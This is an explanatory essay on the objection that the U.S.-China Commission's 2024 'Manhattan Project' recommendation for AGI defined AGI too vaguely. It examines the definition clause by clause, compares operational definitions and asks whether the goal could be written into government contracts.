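# The objection that the U.S.-China Commission's "Manhattan Project" for AGI had too vague a definition of AGI

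## What the Commission recommended and how it defined AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the range of mental work. Critics objected that the Commission's one-sentence definition of AGI is too vague for anyone to tell when the goal has been met.

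The Commission is a bipartisan advisory body that describes itself, on the web page for its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), as part of the legislative branch. Congress created it in October 2000 to monitor and investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, report on this every year, and recommend laws or executive action where appropriate. It cannot pass laws or fund programs, so a member of Congress who supports one of its recommendations still has to introduce a bill and secure the votes and funding.

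The Commission's chairman, Robin Cleveland, and vice chair, Reva Price, sent the 2024 report to Congress on November 19. In the letter that opens the executive summary, the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), they wrote that all 12 members had voted to approve the report, after six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses. The AGI program comes first among the ten recommendations that the commissioners picked out as most important, which are not in chapter order. It also comes first among all 32 recommendations in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), though that list simply follows the order of the chapters.

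In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) took the unanimous vote as a sign of strong bipartisan consensus on China policy. But the vote is weak evidence of what any commissioner thought about one sentence in a report of nearly 800 pages.

### The text of the recommendation

The Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Its model was the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. That project began in 1942 and tested its first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945.

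In the next sentence, the Commission wrote that AGI "is generally defined as" systems that are "as good as or better than human ..." (the parity clause) and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" (the superiority clause). A cognitive domain is a kind of mental work, such as language, mathematics or planning, though the Commission did not list any.

Two actions for Congress follow, which the Commission presented as "among" those it recommends:

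- Give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Authority of this kind lets an agency commit itself to a supplier for several years at a time. The work should advance at a pace and scale that fit "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".
- Direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating", the highest priority rating for orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

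Congress could grant the contracting authority, and the secretary could rate the orders, without a settled definition of AGI. The definition matters for the program's aim, which is the capability the United States is supposed to acquire.

### AGI and superintelligence

Many definitions of AGI are in use, and most require a system to equal people in some way. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at the great majority of mental tasks, but notes that definitions vary. It also quotes a 1997 definition that came out of work on international security and so is closer to the Commission's than most. That definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do the thinking in essentially any industrial or military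 operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

Superintelligence is a higher level than AGI, at which AI exceeds the best humans at essentially all mental work. A system that did most office work about as well as a competent employee might count as AGI in the common sense and still be far from superintelligence. The Commission did not use the word "superintelligence" in its recommendation, but its superiority clause describes something very close to it. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) therefore described the proposal as a race to build "superintelligent AI". His criticism of the definition's wording is the most direct published statement of the objection.

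The confusion over the term "AGI" predates the Commission's recommendation. The essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, says that AGI has never been well defined and has become no clearer as it has grown more important, so some experts think it is decades away while others think it has already arrived. *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by researchers from 30 institutions, makes the same complaint and proposes a measurable definition.

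The Commission's wording did not become standard in Congress either. At a hearing seven months later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* and described its rogue machines as a form of AGI, meaning AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention (U.S. Congress, 2025). He kept the Commission's idea of parity with humans but left out the comparison with the sharpest human minds, and he added independence of action, which the Commission had not mentioned. He shared the Commission's worry about China but had a different kind of machine in mind, although he was speaking loosely to make a point about China and should not be held to his exact wording.

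### "Surpass" or "usurp"

Two versions of the Commission's definition are in circulation, and they differ by one verb. Cate Burgan, in the trade publication MeriTalk, quoted the Commission as writing that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The Washington Times (2024) printed the same verb a week after the report came out. Lovely, writing on the day of release, quoted "surpass". So did the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson, the other main critic of the definition, in *Laughable Madness*, published through the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM).

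The reporters' word "usurp" is the Commission's own, but it appears only on the *Recommendations* web page, which lists the Commission's advice to Congress by year. It was still there in February 2026. The report itself has "surpass" in all three places where the recommendation appears: the executive summary, the chapter on emerging technologies and the full list at the back. The web entry has no note about the difference. Someone may have miscopied the sentence onto the website, or the website may preserve an earlier draft.

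The verb changes the meaning somewhat. Surpassing people at a task means doing it better than they do, which a contest can in principle show, while usurping them means taking their place, usually without any right to it. Read literally, "usurp" would make AGI depend partly on whether people had given up their work to machines or lost it to them, though a system could be better than every living chemist without having replaced one. That would be a stranger goal for a government program than the one in the report. But "surpass" is the word in the report and the one Lovely and Thórisson quoted, so the objection has to be judged by that word.

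### What the report offers in support

The Commission wrote "generally defined as," which is a claim about how people use the term, but it gave no source. It also did not return to the subject. Lovely found "only a handful of mentions of AGI" in the whole report, all in the sections that recommend racing to build it.

The chapter that the recommendation belongs to, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, was the natural place to explain what AGI meant. In its section on AI, which takes up more than 25 pages, the Commission compared the two countries' chips, computing power, generative models, data, researchers and military uses of AI, and judged the United States to be ahead in most of the building blocks. The section covers details such as Huawei's software and China's data centers but never mentions AGI, the capability that the program is meant to acquire.

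The Commission defined several other technical terms more carefully than AGI, the subject of its leading recommendation. It cited a source for its definition of AI and added a footnote on machine learning and deep learning. It took its definition of cloud computing word for word from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. It also explained large language models, computing power and the terawatt-hour. It introduced its definitions of "public cloud" and AGI with the same phrase, "generally defined as", but for "public cloud" it quoted Microsoft and cited the page.

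The Commission named no test for AGI, though the same chapter discusses how hard it is to measure what AI models can do. It quoted the view that assessing them "is an art, not a science", and reported analysts' opinion that benchmarking, the practice of scoring models on standard tests, remains a moving target. A footnote notes that in June 2023 the Chinese company Baidu announced that its Ernie 3.5 model had beaten OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 on several measures, including a set of more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. On a separate test that a group of U.S. universities had developed, Ernie 3.5 scored below both. If the choice of test can change how three chatbots rank, it could also decide whether a system is "as good as" people.

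It also set no budget or deadline, and did not say which agency should run the program or who should judge whether it had succeeded. Anna Tong noted in her Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the Commission had given no specific investment strategies.

Some of the Commission's other recommendations were more exact. It wanted a report on North American trade within 90 days and a classified assessment of Chinese military command systems within 60, and it proposed ending a customs exemption for goods worth less than $800. In asking for wider powers to recall dangerous products, it spelled out what would count as a "substantial product hazard". These are easier to define than a new technology, so its recommendation on quantum technology is a better comparison. The Commission gave no sum or date there either, but it did ask a named White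 House office to draw up a roadmap for the quantum supply chain. It gave no such instruction to work out the details of the AGI program.

One place to look for the missing reasoning is the hearing the Commission drew on for this chapter, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), held on February 1, 2024. None of its three panels had AGI in its title, and Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who opened the hearing, did not use the term. He called AI "a factory for intelligence", a system that can "solve any puzzle", and his examples were finding a weakness in software, predicting a chess move and locating tanks in a satellite image. This is a broad idea of machine intelligence, and perhaps an early form of the Commission's definition, but it includes no comparison with humans and no way to measure intelligence. By the day of the report's release,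 Helberg was telling Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI", a claim for which Lovely found no evidence in the report.

The proposal probably came after the public hearing on the subject. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table" with his colleagues. His name is missing from the list of commissioners in the February transcript but appears in the November report.

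The Commission received classified briefings in 2024, and it puts some of what it learns from them into a classified annex. The annex might well contain evidence about Chinese plans. It seems unlikely to contain a definition of AGI, since Congress would need to write one into a public law and companies would have to work towards it.

Kuiken explained the idea mostly in terms of speed. He told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to find out that China had pulled ahead. When Axios asked what the AGI project would entail, he answered that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the government would need contracts with AI companies, a matter the Commission had "sort of left" to the executive branch. He did not define AGI in the condensed interview that Axios published.

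## What the definition requires, clause by clause

Lovely raised his objection in a few sentences near the end of Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He asked whether AGI is something "as good" as humans or something that "surpasses" the smartest of them, and concluded that "it's not clear what it would even mean to achieve it". In steps, the argument runs:

1. The parity clause requires a system to be at least as good as humans.
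2. The superiority clause requires it to be better than the best humans.
3. A system could meet the first requirement and fall well short of the second.
4. The Commission did not say which of the two would complete the program.
5. So nobody can tell what completing it would mean.

Lovely explicitly set aside the usual difficulty of defining and measuring AGI. His objection is narrower, and he thought anyone could see the problem without technical expertise. The objection would be much weaker if the definition's two clauses fit together on some natural reading, and at least two readings might make them fit.

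### Two readings of the sentence

On the first reading, both clauses are criteria joined by "and", so a system has to meet both. The clauses are then consistent, because any system that met the superiority clause would also meet the parity clause. If it outscored the best human at every task, it would also outscore whichever humans the parity clause refers to, since none of them can score higher than the best human.

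On this reading, the goal is clear in outline and extremely high, and is what other writers call superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, puts AGI at roughly the level of the median human and reserves "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The weakness of this reading is that it makes the parity clause redundant, and people who mean "better than the best" do not usually begin by writing "as good as or better than".

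On the second reading, parity with humans defines AGI, and surpassing the sharpest minds is a prediction about what such systems would go on to do. Parity would then be the goal. The change of verb might support this reading, since AGI systems "are" as good as humans but "would" surpass the sharpest minds. The prediction also has some technical support. *From AGI to ASI* says that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. But the Commission wrote "every", which is a much stronger claim than "many". It also put both clauses after the words "is generally defined as", which is an odd place for a forecast, and the change of verb may just be loose drafting.

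Journalists also interpreted the one-sentence definition differently within a month of its publication. In *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*, Rinko (2024) wrote in the trade publication eWeek that AGI means AI equal to or better than humans, leaving out the superiority clause. Tong's Reuters report likewise described systems as smart as humans or smarter. Lovely, by contrast, wrote of a race to build superintelligence.

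Lovely was right that the sentence is ambiguous, but his conclusion is slightly too strong, because each reading gives the goal a meaning. The problem is that the Commission did not choose between them. The first reading fits the words better, but the second is perhaps closer to what the commissioners had in mind, since Kuiken told Axios that AGI was where "everyone is headed", which sounds like the ordinary sense of the term.

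### Which humans, which domains and which tasks

Choosing a reading would still leave several gaps. The phrase "generally defined" is unsourced, and it is inaccurate because the common definitions are weaker than the Commission's. METR quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". METR's own working definition is AI that can do "the vast majority" of non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. Both definitions allow exceptions that the Commission's "all" and "every" rule out.

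The parity clause also lacks a comparison group. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak AGI, which performs at the level of an average person, from partial AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level, and full AGI, which can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level. "Human capabilities" could fit any of these. It could even mean everything that any human can do, which would make the parity clause nearly as demanding as the superiority clause. "The sharpest human minds" is more definite, but the best chemist and the best negotiator are different people, so a system would have to beat each of them at their own specialty.

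The definition also doesn't list the "cognitive domains", and Thórisson would add that science has no theory of intelligence from which to derive a list. The superiority clause refers to "every task" without the word "cognitive", which matters because AGI hasn't always meant only mental work. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* recounts that people in the field once expected AGI to do physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car, and narrowed the idea when robotics fell behind. The Commission presumably meant mental tasks, since it was comparing machines with minds.

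Taken literally, "every" makes the superiority clause impossible to satisfy, because people already do some tasks as well as they can be done. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, and no machine can add two and two more correctly than a schoolchild. A machine could add them faster, but the Commission did not mention speed. A sensible reader will soften "every" to "nearly every", and then someone has to decide how many exceptions to allow and which ones. Testers could refute a claim about every task by finding one failure, but they could never prove it, because they can only try a sample of tasks.

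### An invented example

Suppose examiners score a system in ten domains, and in each domain the median adult scores 50, a trained expert 80 and the best human 95. These numbers are made up.

| Domain | System's score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98 |
| General knowledge | 97 |
| Language | 90 |
| Reasoning | 88 |
| Hearing | 86 |
| Vision | 84 |
| Social understanding | 82 |
| Planning | 70 |
| Learning new skills | 62 |
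| Long-term memory | 55 |

The average is 81.2. Whether the system is AGI depends on what the examiners take the definition to require:

| Requirement | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| At least equal to the median adult in every domain | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| At least equal to a trained expert in every domain | 7 of 10 | No |
| At least equal to a trained expert on average | 81.2 against 80 | Yes |
| Better than the best human in every domain | 2 of 10 | No |

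The word "all" in the parity clause means that a high average score is not enough. If the system's memory score were 45 instead of 55, it would fail even against the median adult, although its average would still be above the expert's. But the word leaves open whether the comparison is with the median adult or the expert, and which domains count. If the examiners had left out planning, learning and memory, the system would match the expert in all seven remaining domains.

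The choice of domains matters least for the superiority clause, which this system fails unless the examiners keep only mathematics and general knowledge. Even then, a high score for the whole domain would not be enough, because a system that scores 98 in mathematics could still be worse than some mathematician at many individual tasks.

### AI systems in late 2026

Real systems are about as uneven as the invented one. On the problem of how fast matrices can be multiplied, AI has surpassed the sharpest human minds of the past fifty years. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as n to the power 2.25. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3, decades of human work had brought it down to about 2.37, and many researchers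 expected the answer to be 2. A computer has checked part of the 111-page paper's argument, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and the computer scientist Amir Shpilka soon wrote it up independently in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

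AI did much worse at AI research, a task closer to the AI companies' own business. In July 2026, researchers published early evidence that AI agents could handle the engineering in an AI research project but struggled with other critical parts. The same failures appeared when the researchers repeated the test with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and different supporting software.

If "every task" is a criterion, failures like these show that the agents were not AGI, whatever they proved in mathematics. If the comparison is with the median adult, the failures hardly matter, because most adults could not have begun the work. The comparison with experts is the hardest to judge, because trained researchers also struggle with some of their projects.

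The same confusion arose in March 2026, when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reported that Huang was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked whether AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Kahn wrote that few AI researchers accept Fridman's test, and that the models of the time trailed even average people at more ordinary abilities, such as learning from experience and keeping long-term memories.

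Later in the same podcast, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. That remark would contradict his claim that AGI had arrived if the superiority clause were the standard, since people are still better at building Nvidia, but not if Fridman's test were. Huang and his critics could therefore have agreed on every fact about the models and still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

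### How operational definitions would fill the gaps

An operational definition names the tests and scores that decide whether something counts. Researchers had made a start on one a year before the Commission's report. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind ranked systems by how they compare with people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarize the five levels:

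- **Emerging:** equivalent to unskilled humans
- **Competent:** at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks
- **Expert:** at the 90th percentile
- **Virtuoso:** at the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than all humans

The Commission could have removed the ambiguity Lovely identified by adding one word from this scale and asking for "competent" or "superhuman" AGI. The scale might also explain the ambiguity, though this is only a guess. Morris and colleagues applied the term "AGI" to general systems at all five levels, and a one-sentence summary of that range could resemble the Commission's definition.

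*Levels of AGI* does not specify which tasks to test or how many count as "most". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that Morris and colleagues treated a system's breadth as a choice between "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead proposed five grades of breadth, one of which requires a system to operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains.

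Dan Hendrycks and colleagues were more specific in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They compared AI with a well-educated adult. They took ten domains from a standard psychological model of human abilities, weighted them equally, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

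Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They also expected different graders to give different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, rates the approach highly for naming its comparison group exactly, but calls for disclosure of the discretionary choices about tests, weights and certification. The scale can measure parity with a highly proficient educated adult, but because it stops there, even a perfect score would not show that a system had surpassed the sharpest human minds, as the Commission's wording requires.

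Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which also divides cognition into ten parts, but different ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Speed, which makes up a tenth of the score for Hendrycks and colleagues, is not on this list, and Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately. They count control of a body or robot as part of generation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills. If two teams of specialists can draw up such different lists, the Commission could not take the meaning of "all cognitive domains" for granted.

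Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what share of the adults each system beats in each of ten faculties. They describe three possible results: below the median in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten. Kahn took the second result to be their threshold for AGI, but they say only that such a system can match at least half the sample and would probably do well in many real settings.

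Much of this plan still has to be developed, as Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Outside tools also complicate testing, since a system that looks up a historical date online demonstrates search rather than memory. They propose testing the whole system with its tools and giving the human participants the same ones.

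They also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample in every faculty, which comes close to the superiority clause. But they noted that the uncertainty of a maximum score is hard to estimate, and that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. A representative sample would probably not include the world's best mathematician. So the operational definitions largely repair the parity clause, but the superiority clause remains hard to test, even for specialists in such tests.

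### Replies to the objection

No commissioner appears to have responded to Lovely's criticism of the wording, but some of his readers responded to his wider list of mistakes. He had pointed out that the Commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company. One reader welcomed the post as important pushback but thought these complaints were irrelevant or even harmful. He argued that people can get technical details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely replied that these were basic factual errors and incoherent statements, and that such sloppiness should affect how seriously people take the report.

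The reader had a point about "ChatGPT-3", since correcting the name would not affect the recommendation. But changing the definition from superiority to parity would change what the program is supposed to build. The reader's argument supports the view that AGI is important, which Lovely had not denied, but it doesn't help identify the point at which the United States would have acquired AGI.

Another possible reply is that people would know AGI when they saw it. Kahn describes the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person in a text conversation, as an early version of this idea. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition even though it lacked most human mental skills. People might more reliably recognize a system that beat every expert at nearly everything, since it would satisfy any reading of the definition. Recognition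 is least reliable for systems with uneven abilities, like those of 2026.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, opposed the program as a "suicide race". In a statement issued the day after the report, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) treated the idea of a machine better than humans as definite enough to draw conclusions from. He argued that a machine better than people at thinking and solving problems in general would "by definition" also be better at AI research. It could therefore improve and copy itself at a terrifying rate, he argued, and nobody would know how to control it.

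This works if "better than humans" means better than AI researchers at AI research. It does not follow for a system that merely outperforms the median adult, who cannot do AI research. Tegmark later co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which distinguishes these abilities. It defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult and has a separate category, "Recursive AI", for systems that can run the whole cycle of AI research without human input. According to the paper, such strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. The two positions are compatible, because surpassing humans is a higher bar than matching a well-educated adult. But the danger Tegmark described depends on which clause of the Commission's definition sets the goal.

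He could oppose the program without settling that. If one plausible reading of the goal leads to a machine that nobody can control, that is a reason not to start, even if it is unclear exactly what would count as reaching the goal.

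## Whether a government could write contracts for it

The Commission wanted the program to use multiyear contracts, so the executive branch would have to turn its goal into terms that a company could sign. Lovely did not argue that this was impossible, and no procurement specialist seems to have either. Such an argument can be based on the federal purchasing rules, and it goes further than Lovely's because even a consistent definition can be useless to a buyer.

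### What a buyer needs

Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. On June 18, 2025, the council in charge of the FAR released a new version of Part 11, which covers how agencies describe what they need (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). Nearly all agencies have adopted the council's new texts as temporary departures from the old rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Permanent rules are coming in three batches. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first in June 2026, and by late September the council had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings it plans.

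The new Part 11, published as *FAR Overhaul*, tells officials to state requirements, as far as practicable, as functions to be performed, performance required or essential physical characteristics. The Commission's definition does describe performance, so it has roughly the right form. The trouble starts when an agency tries to use it:

1. **Describing the result.** Bidders have to know what to build. A system that matches the median adult and one that beats every living expert are different products at very different prices.
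2. **Accepting delivery.** An acceptance test is the check by which a buyer decides that a contractor has delivered what was ordered. The Commission named no tests, scores or examiners.
3. **Comparing bidders.** Suppose one company offers to match the median adult in every domain within three years, while another offers to beat the best mathematicians within one year but expects its system to have a poor long-term memory. The definition does not rank these offers. The agency would have to write its own scoring rule, and the choice of rule would pick the winner.
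4. **Ending payment.** Without an acceptance test, the contractor cannot show that it has finished and the agency cannot show that it hasn't.

Under Part 11, an agency can charge a contractor an agreed sum for late delivery if timing matters enough, as it presumably does in a race. But nobody could prove that AGI was late without a way to tell whether it had been delivered.

Thórisson came close to this objection in his essay for IIIM. He predicted that the people who had spent the money would need something to show for it and would present the result "as the real deal", with some "re-defining of terms". Redefining terms is much easier when the contract doesn't define them precisely.

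Part 11 is less strict than the objection implies, however. Agencies may describe performance levels as targets instead of minimum requirements. They should let bidders comment on the requirements and treat specifications as guidance at first, making final decisions as design and development proceed. The Commission was also advising Congress, not inviting bids, and few people would expect an acceptance test at that stage. Still, the Commission's sentence would be very little help to the officials who had to write such a test.

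### What a DX rating would do

The Commission's second request, for a DX rating, concerns which orders suppliers fill first. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put certain national defense and energy orders first. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Act, has two ratings. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. All DX orders rank equally.

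Suppose a chipmaker has promised its next batch to a phone company and then receives a DO order for radar parts and a DX order for an AI data center. If it can't meet all three delivery dates, it has to supply the data center first, then the radar, then the phones, regardless of who ordered first. The DX rating also passes down the supply chain, so the chipmaker's orders for the materials it needs to supply the data center are rated DX too.

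The Commission asked for a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". It might have meant only advanced chips, or also memory, cooling equipment, power transformers and the concrete for data centers. Many of these items also go into hospitals, factories and weapons. The wider the category, the less the rating achieves, because DX orders have no priority over each other.

This second vagueness is separate from the first, because even with a perfect definition of AGI, officials would not know whether a transformer belongs to the "ecosystem". It is much easier to fix. Ratings apply to orders that support an approved program, and the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has to approve the program in writing. The Commission said it wanted the rating so that "this project receives national priority", so the secretary could limit the rating to orders for the project.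 Officials could list those orders without agreeing on what AGI means.

### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Thórisson's main criticism was scientific: he argued that the Manhattan Project applied an already verified theory of nuclear energy from physics, the oldest and most developed science. AGI has no widely accepted definition, even among experts, and he called most theories of intelligence "proto-theories at best". He compared the Commission's program to a Manhattan Project for alchemy in the 1100s. He thinks good definitions of AGI exist, especially one by the AI researcher Pei Wang, but says the field has neglected them.

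The comparison is good, but it shows that lacking a theory is different from lacking an acceptance test. Alchemists had no sound theory of matter, but if one had made gold, his customers could have confirmed it by rubbing it on a touchstone. Engineers can succeed without a theory. Mine owners bought steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of them in 1824, and they could judge an engine by how much water it pumped for a given weight of coal. The builders of the atomic bomb had both a theory and a test, and the explosion in New Mexico made the result obvious to everyone who watched.

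Thórisson's demand for a theory looks weaker now than when he made it. He expected a "linear and disappointing continuation" of existing AI, and noted that models as advanced as GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe. Two years later AI had settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, without the theory of intelligence he thought necessary. He could still be right that AGI in the Commission's strictest sense needs such a theory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but that survey also predates most of the recent progress. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, however, describes the race as relying on "known math and model architectures", with the innovation coming in refinement, chips and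 scale. If so, AI is now closer to having an engineering base than Thórisson thought.

Levin and Maas had already asked when a crash program for AGI would make sense in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020). Their answer depends on what they call a problem's surface area, meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. They argue that in 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 scientists had divided the problem into parts such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, and money could speed up each of them. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway". They thought it most likely that AGI would have a runway but had not reached it by 2020.

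Part of their evidence was that no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies could have afforded it. They estimated that a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year. In October 2025, OpenAI alone agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Such spending doesn't prove that AGI is near, since much of the computing will serve paying customers, but it weakens the argument that investors would be spending more if it were.

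A buyer could use the runway to decide when to start, but not when to stop. Levin and Maas did define the end point, with separate definitions for AGI and superintelligence. They describe AGI as at least at human level in every cognitive domain, and superintelligence as greatly surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task. The Commission's sentence looks very much like those two definitions joined by "and".

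The United States has tried something similar before. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative to pursue what Levin and Maas say we would now call AGI. They think DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway. The AI Now Institute calls the program a failure even "on the terms it set for itself". DARPA had at least set terms by which people could judge the program, and nobody could reach so clear a verdict if they had only the Commission's one-sentence definition to go by.

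In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) names the Manhattan Project framing as one of three neglected aspects of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. She quotes the Commission's recommendation but replaces "AGI" with "advanced AI", a much looser goal that existing systems arguably meet. She also points out that the heads of AI companies decide when to release models to the public, and that the harm comes later, from what users do with them. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

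The government owned the bombs it paid for in the Manhattan Project, whereas an AI company might supply the same system to the Pentagon and to millions of subscribers. The Commission wanted the United States to "acquire" AGI but did not say whether that meant owning the system, licensing it or just having an American company that sells it. A contract would have to specify which, even if the Commission had defined AGI well.

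### AGI as a term in a real contract

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. Willison thought the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was not concrete enough for such a contract.

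The companies seem to have thought so too. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this was in addition to a capability test much like the one in the charter. Accountants can work with a profit figure more easily than with "most economically valuable work", although they would still have to estimate what a system was able to earn. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence, because it also depends on how many customers a product has and whether OpenAI charges for it.

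In October 2025 the companies agreed that if OpenAI declared it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim (Microsoft 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. An outside judge made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft's announcement did not explain what standard the panel would apply.

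The arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took this to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

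Two companies with strong reasons to get the wording right tried a profit threshold and then a panel, and ended up with dates and a cap. This is good evidence that AGI makes a poor contract term. It is weaker evidence against the Commission's program, because Microsoft had not ordered AGI from OpenAI, and the clause only determined when certain rights and payments would end. A government that paid for AGI as a product would have to rely more on the definition than Microsoft and OpenAI did. But the two companies also showed that businesses can make very large AI deals without agreeing on what AGI is.

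### How agencies pay for work they cannot fully specify

Kuiken was content to leave the contracts to the executive branch. He cited as precedents the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project, which he told Axios in February 2025 "were all contracts with industry" to put a man on the moon or develop the bomb.

Kuiken's two examples help his case in one respect, because both projects were contracted out in parts. No company had a contract to put a man on the moon, but Grumman had one for the lunar lander, and in the Manhattan Project DuPont had one for the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. An agency could contract for parts of AGI in the same way, without ever using the Commission's definition as a requirement. But NASA could specify a lander because it knew what the whole mission had to do, and both projects had an end point that anyone could recognize.

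Agencies also have several ways to buy work whose end result they cannot describe. The first is an ordinary research contract under Part 35 of the FAR. (The council proposed a new version of that part in September 2026.) The government has long accepted that researchers often cannot describe their work or methods precisely in advance. An agency can therefore cover a contractor's costs and ask for a set amount of effort instead of a finished product. For example, it might pay for 50 researchers to work on long-term memory for two years and report what they find, and the contract would end on schedule even if they failed.

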